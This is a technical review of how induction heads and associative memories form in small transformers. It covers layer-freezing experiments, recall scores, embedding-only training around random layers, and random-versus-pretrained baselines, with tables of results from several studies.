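Recall for an untrained O₂ or K₂ is near 1 in 65, as it was for the random matrix in the earlier example. For K₁ the candidates are position vectors, so recall starts at about 1 in 256 if all 256 are included. F has to store a whole distribution for each character instead of a single partner, so Bietti and colleagues measured how far its predictions diverged from the true character frequencies.

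### Freezing layers until iteration 300

In the main freezing experiment, the researchers removed F and trained the network only on the outputs that an induction head can predict. They froze some of the three remaining matrices for the first 300 steps, then trained all three. Each step used 512 new sequences with five triggers each.

When O₂ stayed frozen, training K₁ and K₂ achieved nothing. When O₂ trained alone, it learned the correct associations, even though K₁ and K₂ kept their random values and attention was nearly uniform. In-context accuracy stayed poor until K₁ and K₂ were also trained. Attention then focused on the relevant characters, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

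Learning K₂ with K₁ frozen was easier than learning K₁ with K₂ frozen, but training both together seemed to help. Bietti and colleagues call this top-down learning because the matrices nearest the output are learned first.

The order arises because the error signal reaches K₂ through O₂. Attending more to the "m" after an earlier "t" improves the prediction only if O₂ turns the attended "m" into a higher score for "m". With a random O₂, attending to that "m" raises the scores of unrelated characters instead, so training doesn't consistently increase attention to the right position.

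### Why an average over the context is enough

With uniform attention, O₂ receives the average of the vectors for all the characters so far. This average doesn't identify the character that followed the trigger, but across many sequences it shows which characters tend to accompany each answer.

In the paper's simplified analysis, all characters are equally common and the trigger appears exactly twice, the second time at the end of the sequence. If the answer is "m", an "m" must follow the first trigger, and about four more appear by chance. The text therefore contains about five "m"s on average, compared with about four of every other ordinary character. These counts typically vary by about two, and the most common wrong character appears about nine times, so choosing the most frequent character in a single text would usually give the wrong answer.

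Across 100 sequences in which the answer is "m", "m" still appears on average once more than expected, but the average counts of the other characters vary by only 0.2. The largest excess among them due to chance is about 0.5, so "m" stands out. In the actual training data, triggers recur, and each recurrence adds another copy of the output, which strengthens the signal.

A single gradient step makes use of this difference. Starting from zero, and with unlimited data, one step of size η gives

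O₂ = (η/N) Σₖ aₖ (E[x | answer k] − E[x])ᵀ,

where N is the number of characters and x is the averaged vector that reaches O₂. The difference in brackets contains V₂eₖ with a weight of 1/T, where T is the sequence length, because the guaranteed copy of *k* occupies one of T positions. The correct pair therefore scores about η/(NT), and the wrong pairs score about N times less, apart from interference. These scores are tiny, but recall depends only on which candidate scores highest, so it can be perfect after one step while the predictions remain almost random.

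Bietti and colleagues checked this with limited data by computing the one-step estimate from batches of 8,192 characters. A few batches were enough to pick up the associations, and the estimate improved as the dimension of the vectors increased, because the rest of the text then interferes less.

Dimension also affected the speed of ordinary training when only O₂ was trained. With 128 dimensions and a tuned learning rate, O₂ learned its associations within a few iterations. Smaller networks took longer, and an untuned learning rate slowed the smallest ones further. The training error has no suboptimal local minima when only O₂ is trained, so low recall in a small network may only mean that it needs more steps or a better learning rate.

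The one-step estimate also contains unintended associations. The first layer, which also attends uniformly, adds a transformed copy of the answer's vector to every later position. O₂ therefore learns to map this copy, V₂O₁V₁eₖ, to aₖ as well. If the trigger is equally likely to appear first at any position, these unintended associations are about as strong as the intended ones. The recall score excludes them because they aren't among the target pairs. Bietti and colleagues expect them to fade once attention becomes focused.

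Word associations also form under uniform attention in recurrent translation models. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, trained such models with attention frozen to be uniform, then measured how strongly each input word, taken alone, predicted the correct output word. For each output word, they took the input position that a normally trained model attended to most and checked whether the uniform-attention model ranked it in the top 5 per cent by this measure. It did for 29 to 36 per cent of output words on three translation datasets, compared with 6 or 7 per cent by chance. The uniform-attention models had therefore learned many of the word pairs that attention picks out in a normal model.

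Snell and colleagues also built a task on which this kind of learning should fail. The model had to copy its input, but every input contained the same 40 words in a different order, so an average over the words was always the same. Some of the 20 training runs failed. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, every run succeeded.

### The baseline for an induction head

The freezing experiment gives three states of the network to compare.

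| Network | Recall in O₂ | Attention | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 1 in 65 | Nearly uniform | Near chance |
| Only O₂ trained | Correct | Nearly uniform | Poor |
| O₂, K₁ and K₂ trained | Correct | Focused on the relevant characters | Near perfect |

High recall in O₂ does not show that a network has an induction head, since the middle row has the associations in O₂ without one. The first and last rows alone would not reveal this, because recall and accuracy rise together between them. The untrained matrix is the right baseline for the claim that training stored the copying table in O₂. For the claim that the network has an induction head, the baseline has to be a network trained normally except for its frozen attention, which prevents it from forming one.

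Correct recall in both O₂ and K₂ isn't enough for the network to predict correctly. Bietti and colleagues point out that while K₁ is untrained, the first layer averages over all earlier positions, so every position after the first "t" contains some trace of that "t". K₂ therefore makes the later "t" attend to all those positions, not just to the "m". The network then tends to predict the trigger itself, which is usually wrong.

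*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* avoids this problem by defining an induction head by its behaviour. Given a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and copy it. The test covers matching and copying together. Because the tokens are random, the head can't succeed by using word associations learned in training.

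*What needs to go right for an induction head?* supplied parts of the mechanism in ideal form from the start of training and studied how the rest developed. The network received two labelled images and had to label a third from the same class as one of them. Copying improved smoothly from the beginning when matching was supplied, but matching still went through a short plateau before improving when copying was supplied.

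The full network spent a long time at 50 per cent accuracy before its induction heads formed. With five possible labels, blind guessing would give 20 per cent. The network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the text, but not to tell which was right, much like the network in which only O₂ was trained.

This experiment and Bietti and colleagues' freezing schedule both intervene in training, so the order of learning could be an effect of the intervention. Their theorem has a similar limitation because it assumes that O₂, K₂ and K₁ are trained one after another, with a single step each. Its error bounds also require a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length, whereas the sequences in the experiments are about four times longer than the vocabulary.

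When the researchers trained all the layers jointly, however, recall in O₂ still improved early but brought only mild gains in in-context accuracy, because the full mechanism took longer to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a simplified network with three parameters, one each for attention to the previous token, matching and output. It proves that the three always emerge in a fixed order when trained simultaneously, and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

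### Limits of the recall score

Recall on K₂ is easier when the triggers stay the same in every sequence. The test then covers only the pairs for those triggers, as few as one or five, instead of all 65. With five pairs, the score can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and with one pair it is either 0 or 100 per cent. Scores for fixed and varying triggers are therefore not directly comparable.

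Recall also doesn't measure how strong an association is. Suppose K₁ gives the previous position a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0. Its recall is perfect, but Wang and Sato (2025) calculate in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that softmax at position t gives the previous position a weight of only e/(t + e − 1). At position 256 this is about 1 per cent. A score of 10 for the previous position would raise the weight to about 99 per cent without changing recall. In Bietti and colleagues' trained network, K₁'s associations were weaker for late positions, and some of K₂'s were weaker for characters that were rarely triggers.

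Strength matters at the output as well. Wang and Sato show that when attention is sharply focused, the score of a candidate character is approximately

log P(candidate after trigger) + τ × (share of the trigger's earlier occurrences that the candidate followed),

where τ is the strength of the associations in O₂. Suppose "m" has always followed "t" in this text but does so only 0.1 per cent of the time in general, while "h" does so 50 per cent of the time. The network predicts "m" only if τ is greater than about 6.2. With a smaller τ, it predicts "h", even if every matrix has perfect recall.

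Recall can fall for reasons other than forgetting. When F trained along with the attention layers, recall in O₂ and the match between F and the character frequencies both fell slightly toward the end of training. Bietti and colleagues suspect that F had begun to use information from the induction head to improve the predictions. If so, the network had moved away from the solution they worked out by hand, and recall measures only similarity to that solution.

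For the key matrices, the formula as written checks which query scores highest with a given key, whereas attention compares the keys for a given query. The two checks agree for a well-formed memory but can differ while the matrix is still being learned.

A fixed readout can also miss information that a later layer would use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that attends to the matching word in a translation of the text. The head's output doesn't always raise that word's score directly, perhaps because later layers have to process it further. Testing such a head against the unembedding would underestimate what it contributes.

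### Several heads

With one head per layer, a known matrix performs each function. Bietti and colleagues also trained a network with four heads per layer. One first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to previous tokens, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. Any one of their matrices might have low recall even if the heads together solved the task.

Removing heads from a trained network can mislead in a similar way. The image-labelling network had eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only 1 point, and removing any other had almost no effect, but the strongest head could reach 98 per cent by itself. The remaining heads could make up for its absence, so the small drop didn't mean the head was unimportant.

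The mechanism's location can also change between training runs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied attention-only transformers that could solve a task in several ways. The random starting weights determined which solution a network learned, with sharp boundaries between the starting values that favoured each one. A researcher who picks one matrix in advance and tests it across several seeds may therefore find high recall in some runs and low recall in others, even though all the networks solve the task.

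Musat and colleagues propose describing every head's weights in terms of a small set of elementary operations, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match the same token". This allows an automatic search of all the heads for a mechanism. They prove that if a network's weights start as combinations of these operations, the weights remain so throughout training. They show only by experiment that other networks move towards such combinations.

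### Low recall with accurate predictions

Wang and Sato applied the recall score to K₁ in networks much like Bietti and colleagues', but with 256 dimensions. They compared absolute position vectors, which give each position its own vector, with relative ones, which represent the distance between two positions. After training on sequences of 256 characters, recall was above 90 per cent with relative positions. The network with absolute positions failed to store most of the associations beyond position 128.

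The analysis attributes the difference to how often training reinforces each association. With absolute positions, K₁ has to learn a separate association for every position. The signal for position *t* comes from sequences in which a trigger first appears just before *t*, and the strength of the learned association also falls as 1/*t*. With relative positions, examples from all positions reinforce the same association, "one step back".

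However, the gap in recall exaggerates the difference between the networks, because the relative test is easier than the absolute one. The correct answer in the relative test is one step back for every character, while the absolute test has a different correct answer at each of 255 positions.

In another experiment, Wang and Sato trained on sequences of 128 characters and tested on 256. They also report a score for attention to the previous token.

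| Position vectors | Accuracy: first 128 / all 256 positions (%) | Previous-token score: first 128 / all 256 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8 / 79.3 | 0.55 / 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3 / 89.7 | 0.95 / 0.93 |

With absolute positions, the vectors for positions 129 to 256 never occurred in training, so K₁ could not be trained on them. Accuracy over the full length still fell by only 3.5 points. Most triggers appear early, and one correctly processed early occurrence is enough because K₂ matches characters rather than positions. The network is disadvantaged mainly when a trigger first appears after position 128. Low average recall in K₁ therefore doesn't show that the induction head has failed.

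With relative positions, the mechanism doesn't work for unfamiliar characters, because K₁ links "one step back" to each character seen in training. This test doesn't reveal that weakness. Absolute positions avoid it because K₁ links positions only to other positions.

### Training all the parameters

The frozen embeddings make the recall score easy to interpret, but in ordinary transformers the embeddings are trained. Bietti and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, training all the parameters and using a nonlinear feed-forward layer and normalisation. The loss, in-context accuracy and recall scores developed in much the same way. Bietti and colleagues also showed that the product of two matrices, such as the Q and K of a standard head, can hold the same kind of memory as a single matrix.

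This is good evidence that the associations don't arise only because most of the network is frozen, but it changes what the recall score measures. The predicted answer is still the candidate with the largest dot product, but the candidates are now output vectors trained on the answers. If O₂ stayed random, the unembedding could learn to place each aₖ close to O₂V₂eₖ, and the random matrix would then score well, so the floor of 1 in 65 no longer applies. To find the new floor, a researcher would have to freeze O₂ at its random values, train everything else, and measure recall in O₂ again.

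## Training only the embeddings around a frozen network

Zhong and Andreas froze every layer between the embeddings and the unembedding at its random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, position vectors and unembedding. In their two-layer network with a width of 1,024, the frozen layers hold about 25 million weights. The trainable parts hold about 627,000 for the retrieval task and 90,000 for bracket balancing.

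They tried this embedding-only training on four tasks:

- Modular addition: add two numbers from 0 to 198 and give the remainder after division by 199. The network trains on 95 per cent of the 39,601 possible pairs, and the rest form the test set.
- Retrieval: the needle-in-a-haystack task, with up to 30 markers in a prompt.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, written with the last digit first.
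- Bracket balancing: decide whether every bracket in a sequence of up to 60 has a partner in the right order.

The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Embedding-only, width 1,024 / 16 (%) | Fully trained, width 1,024 / 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 / 1.3 | 100.0 / 97.2 |
| Retrieval | 100.0 / 7.5 | 100.0 / 12.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 / 26.6 | 100.0 / 67.5 |
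| Bracket balancing | 100.0 / 87.3 | 92.3 / 100.0 |

At width 1,024, embedding-only training solves all four tasks. The fully trained network scored 92.3 per cent on brackets, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to imperfect training settings. A much smaller fully trained network reached 100 per cent, so the lower score isn't evidence that freezing helps. At width 16, the networks with frozen layers fail, even on modular addition, which full training nearly solves.

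### What a trained readout gets from random activity

Zhong and Andreas also tried training only some of the three trainable parts. Training the unembedding alone amounts to fitting a linear probe to an untrained network. The last column shows a separate baseline of width 512 that replaces attention with a plain running sum over the text.

| Task | Unembedding only (%) | Token and position embeddings only (%) | Token embeddings and unembedding (%) | Running sum (%) |
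|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9 | 68.3 | 100.0 | – |
| Modular addition, test pairs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100.0 | – |
| Retrieval | 17.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 17.7 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3 | 100.0 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
| Bracket balancing | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 |

On modular addition, the unembedding memorised about 18,000 of the training sums but did no better than guessing on the test pairs, where guessing gives 0.5 per cent. It could memorise those sums because the random layers gave different pairs different vectors. A recall test has to use the training pairs, so it would have scored the network at 47.9 per cent even though the network can't add.

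The 17.7 per cent on retrieval is little better than the 14 per cent or so expected from picking a random value from each prompt. The running-sum network, which can't direct attention to a matching marker, also scores 17.7 per cent. The readout has therefore learned roughly which values are in the prompt, but little or nothing about which one belongs to the marker.

For decimal addition, the unembedding-only network, the running-sum network and the embedding-only network of width 16 all score between 26 and 28 per cent. Such similar scores from different systems suggest a baseline that any network reaches without doing addition.

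The 92.3 per cent on brackets is the most misleading figure. Only about a sixth to a third of the generated sequences are balanced, so always answering "unbalanced" would score roughly 67 to 83 per cent. Most of the unbalanced sequences also have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. An untrained attention layer computes something close to an average over the text, so the readout can use the proportions of opening and closing brackets without checking their order. The running-sum network scores 97.3 per cent on this task without selective attention.

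With trained embeddings and a random, fixed unembedding, the network still reaches 100 per cent on retrieval, decimal addition and brackets. The unembedding can't store any answers, so the trained embeddings must lead the frozen layers to produce outputs that line up with its random vectors.

Modular addition is the exception, perhaps because its answers need to be arranged in order. In the successful networks, the embeddings of the numbers lie on a circle, as they do in fully trained networks, so adding a number can work like turning by an angle. Random output vectors aren't arranged this way. Decimal addition depends on the position vectors instead, probably because the network must line up the two numbers' digits.

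### Memorising an arbitrary table

None of these tasks requires the network to store a long list of unrelated facts. To test that ability, Zhong and Andreas used the random table described earlier, which assigns one of 512 numbers to each of 262,144 pairs. They trained two-layer networks of width 128 until accuracy stopped improving.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Bits memorised | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
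|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80.54 | 1,900,177 | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Embedding-only | 4.53 | 106,876 | 262,784 | 0.41 |

Each correct entry counts as 9 bits. The embedding-only network got 11,875 entries right, for a total of 106,876 bits, or 0.41 bits for each of its 262,784 trainable weights.

Freezing removed 60 per cent of the trainable weights but 94 per cent of the memorised information, so having fewer trainable weights can't fully explain the drop. Each key is a pair of tokens, and each token's vector is used in 512 entries. Adjusting a vector to correct one entry therefore disturbs the others, and the frozen layers can't learn to treat particular pairs separately.

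The figure of 0.41 bits does not apply to all frozen networks. At width 1,024, the unembedding alone memorised about 18,000 modular sums, more than the whole embedding-only network memorised here at width 128. Wider random layers give a readout more dimensions.

Predicting ordinary text requires both memorisation and procedures. On simple children's stories, an embedding-only network of width 512 with about 10 million trainable weights reached a prediction loss of 2.64. A fully trained network of width 32, with about 0.7 million weights, did about as well, and the best fully trained networks reached 1.35. The embedding-only network wrote mostly grammatical sentences about the right characters, but the stories made little sense. Adding random layers didn't help, and two-layer networks had lower losses than four-layer ones.

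### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. A subspace is a set of directions within the full space of activity. On their account, a wide random network already computes the desired function on some small subspace, and training adjusts the embeddings until the activity stays mostly within it.

A single attention head shows how this can work. The score between a query token with vector x and an earlier token with vector y is xᵀMy, where M = QᵀK. For two unrelated random vectors, this score is small. But any matrix can be written as

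M = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … ,

where the aᵢ are perpendicular to one another and so are the bᵢ. If training moves the query token's vector towards a₁ and a marker's vector towards b₁, their score approaches s₁ multiplied by the vectors' lengths. A second query and marker can use a₂ and b₂, and so on. The frozen matrix then matches each query to its marker, although the program drew it without reference to the task. A wider matrix offers more of these pairs of directions.

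In the retrieval task, the marker at the end of the prompt has a different token from the same marker earlier in the prompt. Its embedding can therefore be trained separately, and the embeddings can store which query goes with which marker. The frozen layers still have to find the marker in a new prompt and retrieve its value. Zhong and Andreas observed attention patterns that do this the way an induction head does.

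To measure subspace selection, they collected activity on random inputs and calculated the share of its variance along the ten directions in which it varies most. If the variance were spread evenly, that share would be 1 per cent at width 1,024 and 8 per cent at width 128. The three figures in each cell are for the embeddings, the first layer and the second layer.

| Task | Embedding-only (%) | Fully trained (%) |
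|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 72.9 / 63.6 / 44.7 | 42.0 / 21.5 / 13.8 |
| Retrieval | 31.3 / 30.0 / 21.5 | 35.5 / 83.5 / 47.7 |
| Decimal addition | 55.1 / 72.7 / 63.5 | 45.3 / 87.0 / 87.3 |
| Bracket balancing | 74.9 / 85.8 / 80.9 | 72.0 / 99.4 / 98.2 |
| Random table (width 128) | 27.5 / 27.5 / 24.7 | 15.0 / 25.3 / 23.4 |

The activity is concentrated in every case, but not in a few neurons. In the embedding-only networks of width 1,024, the ten most variable neurons account for less than 5 per cent of the variance. The result therefore differs from earlier work that found useful small networks by deleting most of a random network's connections.

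The measurements are weaker evidence for subspace selection in particular. On three of the four procedural tasks, the fully trained network's layers are more concentrated than the frozen network's. Some concentration is also automatic on the bracket task, because it has only four tokens, whose vectors span at most four dimensions. Measuring how much concentration training added would require a random-weight baseline whose embeddings are also untrained, but Zhong and Andreas's tables compare only the two kinds of trained network.

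Their circuit-imitation experiment is a better test because it varies the number of dimensions the task requires. They built small random transformers with widths from 4 to 128 and trained only the embeddings of a larger random transformer to reproduce their predictions. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, while training the whole network worked much better.

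A random network must be far wider than the number of dimensions a task needs in order to solve it. Zhong and Andreas showed by hand that a two-layer transformer of width 6 is enough for modular addition. A random network of width 16 still fails, as one would expect if success depends on a suitable subspace occurring by chance.

### Was the ability there before training?

Zhong and Andreas take these successes as evidence that the abilities were present at initialisation. Another interpretation is that the trained embeddings provide the solution and the random layers serve as general-purpose machinery.

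A theorem by Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, supports giving the embeddings much of the credit. They considered transformers with attention layers only. Suppose one wants to imitate every such transformer with L layers, H heads per layer (at least two), head dimension *d* and input dimension *n*. With probability one, a single random transformer with the same numbers of layers and heads can imitate all of them exactly, given a suitable embedding for each, if its width is at least

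2H(Hᴸ − 1)/(H − 1) × d + Hᴸ × n.

For two layers, two heads, a head dimension of 28 and a vocabulary of 30, this comes to 456.

The proof considers each of the Hᴸ routes that information can take through the heads. Along each route, the random network must reproduce the original's attention weights and its overall transformation of the token vectors. With enough width, these requirements become linear equations for the embedding, which are solvable with probability one when the matrices are random.

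The same frozen network can therefore balance brackets with one embedding, retrieve values with another and give systematically wrong answers with a third. All these abilities are "present" in the network in the same sense, so the presence of any one reveals little about it. Liu and colleagues compare the embedding to a program and the frozen layers to the computer that runs it. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved a related result in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, in which specially constructed prompt vectors replace the embedding.

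The theorem doesn't fully cover Zhong and Andreas's networks. Liu and colleagues extended it to residual connections and some kinds of feed-forward layer, but not to standard layer normalisation. The required width also grows exponentially with depth, and they proved that this growth is unavoidable for any method that reproduces the original network's attention weights.

Training may also fail to find a suitable embedding even when one exists. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a random attention-only network scored 94.4 per cent on brackets but only 29.4 per cent on an induction-head task, where guessing gives 20 per cent. With residual connections and layer normalisation, the induction-head score rose to 96.1 per cent. These experiments also trained the unembedding, which the theorem doesn't require.

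Other evidence shows that the frozen layers contribute to the computation. An embedding gives each number a single vector, regardless of the number it will be added to, so it can't contain the sum of a pair that was never in the training data. The frozen layers have to combine the two vectors, and they do so correctly for every test pair. The running-sum network fails at retrieval, so retrieval also requires attention that depends on the content of the text. But embedding-only training succeeded consistently across ten random starts, so the useful property is general to wide random transformers and doesn't depend on a lucky set of weights.

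Successful training around a frozen part does not by itself show that the frozen part contained useful knowledge. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) ran the reverse experiment, freezing the token embeddings as random black-and-white pixel patterns and training the layers above them. Although the patterns contained no knowledge of language, the language model still learned, but considerably more slowly.

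The evidence is consistent with the random layers providing many possible computations and the embeddings determining which one the network carries out. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained networks develop their mechanisms from those available at initialization or use different ones.

### Pretrained and random layers with the same trainable parts

Full training changes many more weights than embedding-only training, so comparing the two can't isolate what learned layers contribute. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) therefore used a matched frozen baseline to test whether language models learn who did what to whom.

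Four transformers were first trained on Wikipedia articles. Each then received a question and a sentence, such as "Who took the parcel?" and "The neighbour took the parcel inside", and had to mark the answer in the sentence. Two trained vectors scored each position as the possible start or end of the answer. The measure was F1, which combines the share of marked tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that are marked.

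Griffiths and Musolesi compared three arrangements. In one, they froze the pretrained layers and trained the token embeddings and the two answer vectors. In the baseline, they trained the same parts around random layers. In the third, they trained the whole pretrained model. Their normalised score is

E = (F1 with pretrained layers − F1 with random layers) / (F1 with full training − F1 with random layers).

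A score of 0 means pretrained layers are no better than random ones, and a score of 1 means they do as well as full training. The table also includes a stricter test, in which the only trainable embedding is the one for the separator between the question and the sentence.

| Weights in the layers | Trained embeddings: random / pretrained layers | Full training | E | Frozen embeddings: random / pretrained |
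|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 / 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 | 24.4 / 23.9 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 / 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 | 27.4 / 27.9 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 / 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 | 27.8 / 30.5 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 / 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 | 28.0 / 31.6 |

With trained embeddings, pretrained layers add 12 to 19 points over random layers. In the largest model, random layers account for 26.1 of the 44.7 points, all of which one might have credited to the pretrained layers without this baseline.

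The normalised score E falls as the models grow, even though the margin over random layers rises from 12.1 to 18.6 points, because full training improves even faster and enlarges the denominator. A falling E therefore doesn't mean that larger models learned less about semantic roles during pretraining, and the score should be reported with the F1 values.

Griffiths and Musolesi call the frozen arrangement a linear probe, but unlike a usual probe, it changes the network's input during training. The largest model has more than 20 million trainable embedding weights. When nearly all the embedding weights are frozen, the margin shrinks to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and the differences in the two smaller models aren't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the original margin reflects both what the pretrained layers encode and the adaptation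 of the embeddings.

Training the embeddings raises the largest model's F1 by 13 points when its layers are pretrained but lowers it by about 2 points when they are random. The 3.6-point margin with frozen embeddings may therefore understate what the pretrained layers contribute. However, the random baseline might improve with better training settings. Measured against the higher random score of 28.0, obtained with frozen embeddings, the largest model's margin would be 16.7 points instead of 18.6.

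The two models also start with different embeddings, because the baseline is initialized entirely at random while the embeddings around the pretrained layers start from pretrained values. Both models have the same number of trainable weights, but part of the margin between them may come from the pretrained embeddings. Giving both models the same starting embeddings would isolate the contribution of the layers.

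### Frozen pretrained transformers

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) made the comparison of pretrained and random frozen layers prominent in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a model trained only on text, and applied the model to tasks such as classifying images and proteins. They trained new input and output layers, the position vectors, and the scale and shift settings of layer normalisation. The frozen model appeared to match transformers trained in full, which suggested that language training produces general-purpose computation.

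Lu and colleagues' random-layer baseline solved a task that involves comparing two strings of bits. It also reached 91.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against 98.0 per cent for the pretrained layers. The MNIST score isn't evidence of useful computation in the random layers, because Lu and colleagues note that a linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches about 92 per cent.

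Lu and colleagues also gave random layers the mean and variance of the pretrained weights. This closed most of the gap with the pretrained network on MNIST, reaching 97.2 per cent accuracy, and all of it on a test of memory for bit strings, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They concluded that better starting statistics can't explain the benefits of pretraining. That holds for CIFAR-10, but on several other tasks these statistics account for half or more of the gap.

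With the random layers frozen, training only the output layer gave 25 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Also training the small set of layer-normalisation parameters inside the frozen layers raised this to 83 per cent, and adding the input layer raised it to 92 per cent. A baseline comparison that froze the layer-normalisation parameters in one network but trained them in the other would confound their effect with that of pretraining.

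Zhong and Andreas attribute their success to transformers in particular, but the LSTMs they compared against were fully trained. Lu and colleagues help fill this gap because they froze a random LSTM with residual connections and position vectors and trained the parts around it. This LSTM stayed at the 50 per cent chance level on the bit-comparison task that the random transformer solved, although it did slightly better than the transformer on MNIST.

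In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim that frozen pretrained layers match full training. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate, 0.001, for nearly all their tasks, which was too high for networks with no frozen layers. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four tasks, chose the best rate using validation data and repeated each setting with three seeds. The ListOps task in the table requires computing the result of nested operations, such as taking the largest number in a list.

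| Task | Lu and colleagues: frozen random / frozen pretrained (%) | Rothermel and colleagues: frozen random / frozen pretrained / pretrained, fully trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 34.3 / 38.4 | 38.9 / 46.1 / 56.3 |
| MNIST | 91.7 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 98.5 / 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 / 68.2 | 61.8 / 66.3 / 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 36.1 / 38.6 | 44.2 / 54.7 / 67.8 |

With tuned learning rates, full training beat both frozen versions on every task. Frozen pretrained layers still beat frozen random ones, as in the original results, but the margin fell from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST and rose from 2.5 to 10.5 on the single-pixel version of CIFAR-10. The two sets of ListOps results aren't directly comparable, because Rothermel and colleagues also corrected errors in how the data reached the model.

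Applying Griffiths and Musolesi's formula to the tuned results gives 0.41 for ListOps, 0.50 for MNIST, 0.28 for CIFAR-10 and 0.44 for the single-pixel version of CIFAR-10. MNIST scores highest because full training beats random layers by only one point, and pretrained layers recover half of that gap. With a gap this small, a slight change in any of the three accuracies can change the score a lot.

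Factors other than the learning rate can also put a random baseline at a disadvantage. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) trained thin input and output layers around six frozen layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model. The first random control omitted the usual division of attention scores by the square root of the key dimension, so badly scaled attention might have caused its failure. Bektursun therefore added a random GPT-2-style network with the same width and number of heads, and with the usual scaling.

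The corrected random network still did worse than the pretrained layers. On copying bit strings, its error rate was about 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the pretrained layers and 0.50 for guessing. On a robot-control task with a single frozen layer, the pretrained version succeeded 60 per cent of the time and both random versions almost never did. But one of the three pretrained runs failed completely, and the correctly scaled random control was run only once.

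## Freezing attention or feed-forward layers

Embedding-only training freezes the attention and feed-forward layers together, so it can't show which of the two needs training. Dong and colleagues froze them separately and compared the results with a standard Llama-style transformer in which all weights are trained. Frozen-QK freezes the random query and key matrices, Frozen-MLP freezes the random feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), and MixiT uses a fixed random attention pattern. All other weights in these versions are trained, including the embeddings.

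MixiT's attention pattern has the form I + W − W̄. The identity matrix I passes on each position's own value vector, and W adds small random amounts from other positions. Subtracting the averages W̄ makes the weights for each position sum to one. Some of these weights are negative, which softmax never produces. Llama-style models mark position by rotating the queries and keys, but MixiT has neither, so it uses trained position vectors. MixiT and Frozen-QK therefore differ in other ways besides whether their attention depends on the text.

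### How random queries and keys can produce learned attention

As in embedding-only training, Frozen-QK can learn where to attend by moving token vectors towards directions that its random query and key matrices already match. It has more ways to do this because its trained value, output and feed-forward matrices can also change the vectors between attention layers.

An induction head needs an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Rotating the queries and keys makes the attention score between two positions depend on the distance between them. If all the token vectors share a component, it adds a term to the score, and this term depends only on distance. Training could adjust the component until the term is largest one step back. The trained value and output matrices could then copy the previous token in a form that the second layer's frozen matrices match with the current token.

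Dong and colleagues observed both steps in a trained Frozen-QK network. A first-layer head attended to the previous token, and a second-layer head retrieved the correct value. Bietti and colleagues had earlier frozen the value matrices and trained the keys, and also got an induction head. The mechanism can therefore form with random queries and keys or with random values, as long as other matrices are trained.

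MixiT can't form an induction head, because it has no way to give more weight to a position that holds a matching token.

### Which tasks distinguish learned from random attention

The table gives the results for retrieval (the needle-in-a-haystack task with up to 30 pairs), four other synthetic tasks, sentiment classification and language modelling. A dash means the comparison didn't include Frozen-MLP.

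| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (%) | 100 | 97.01 | 100 | 11.24 |
| Decimal addition (%) | 98.58 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Bracket balancing (%) | 95.80 | 97.38 | – | 96.17 |
| Modular addition (%) | 100 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Random table (%) | 100 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews (%) | 90.55 | 90.86 | – | 92.56 |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | – | 3.73 |
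| Educational web text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | – | 4.08 |

MixiT scores far lower on retrieval than the other models. Picking a random value from each prompt would score about 14 per cent, so MixiT's 11.24 per cent is no evidence that it matches markers to values. Frozen-QK's 97.01 per cent shows that the task needs attention that depends on the text, but hardly needs learned query and key matrices. The task doesn't need learned feed-forward layers at all.

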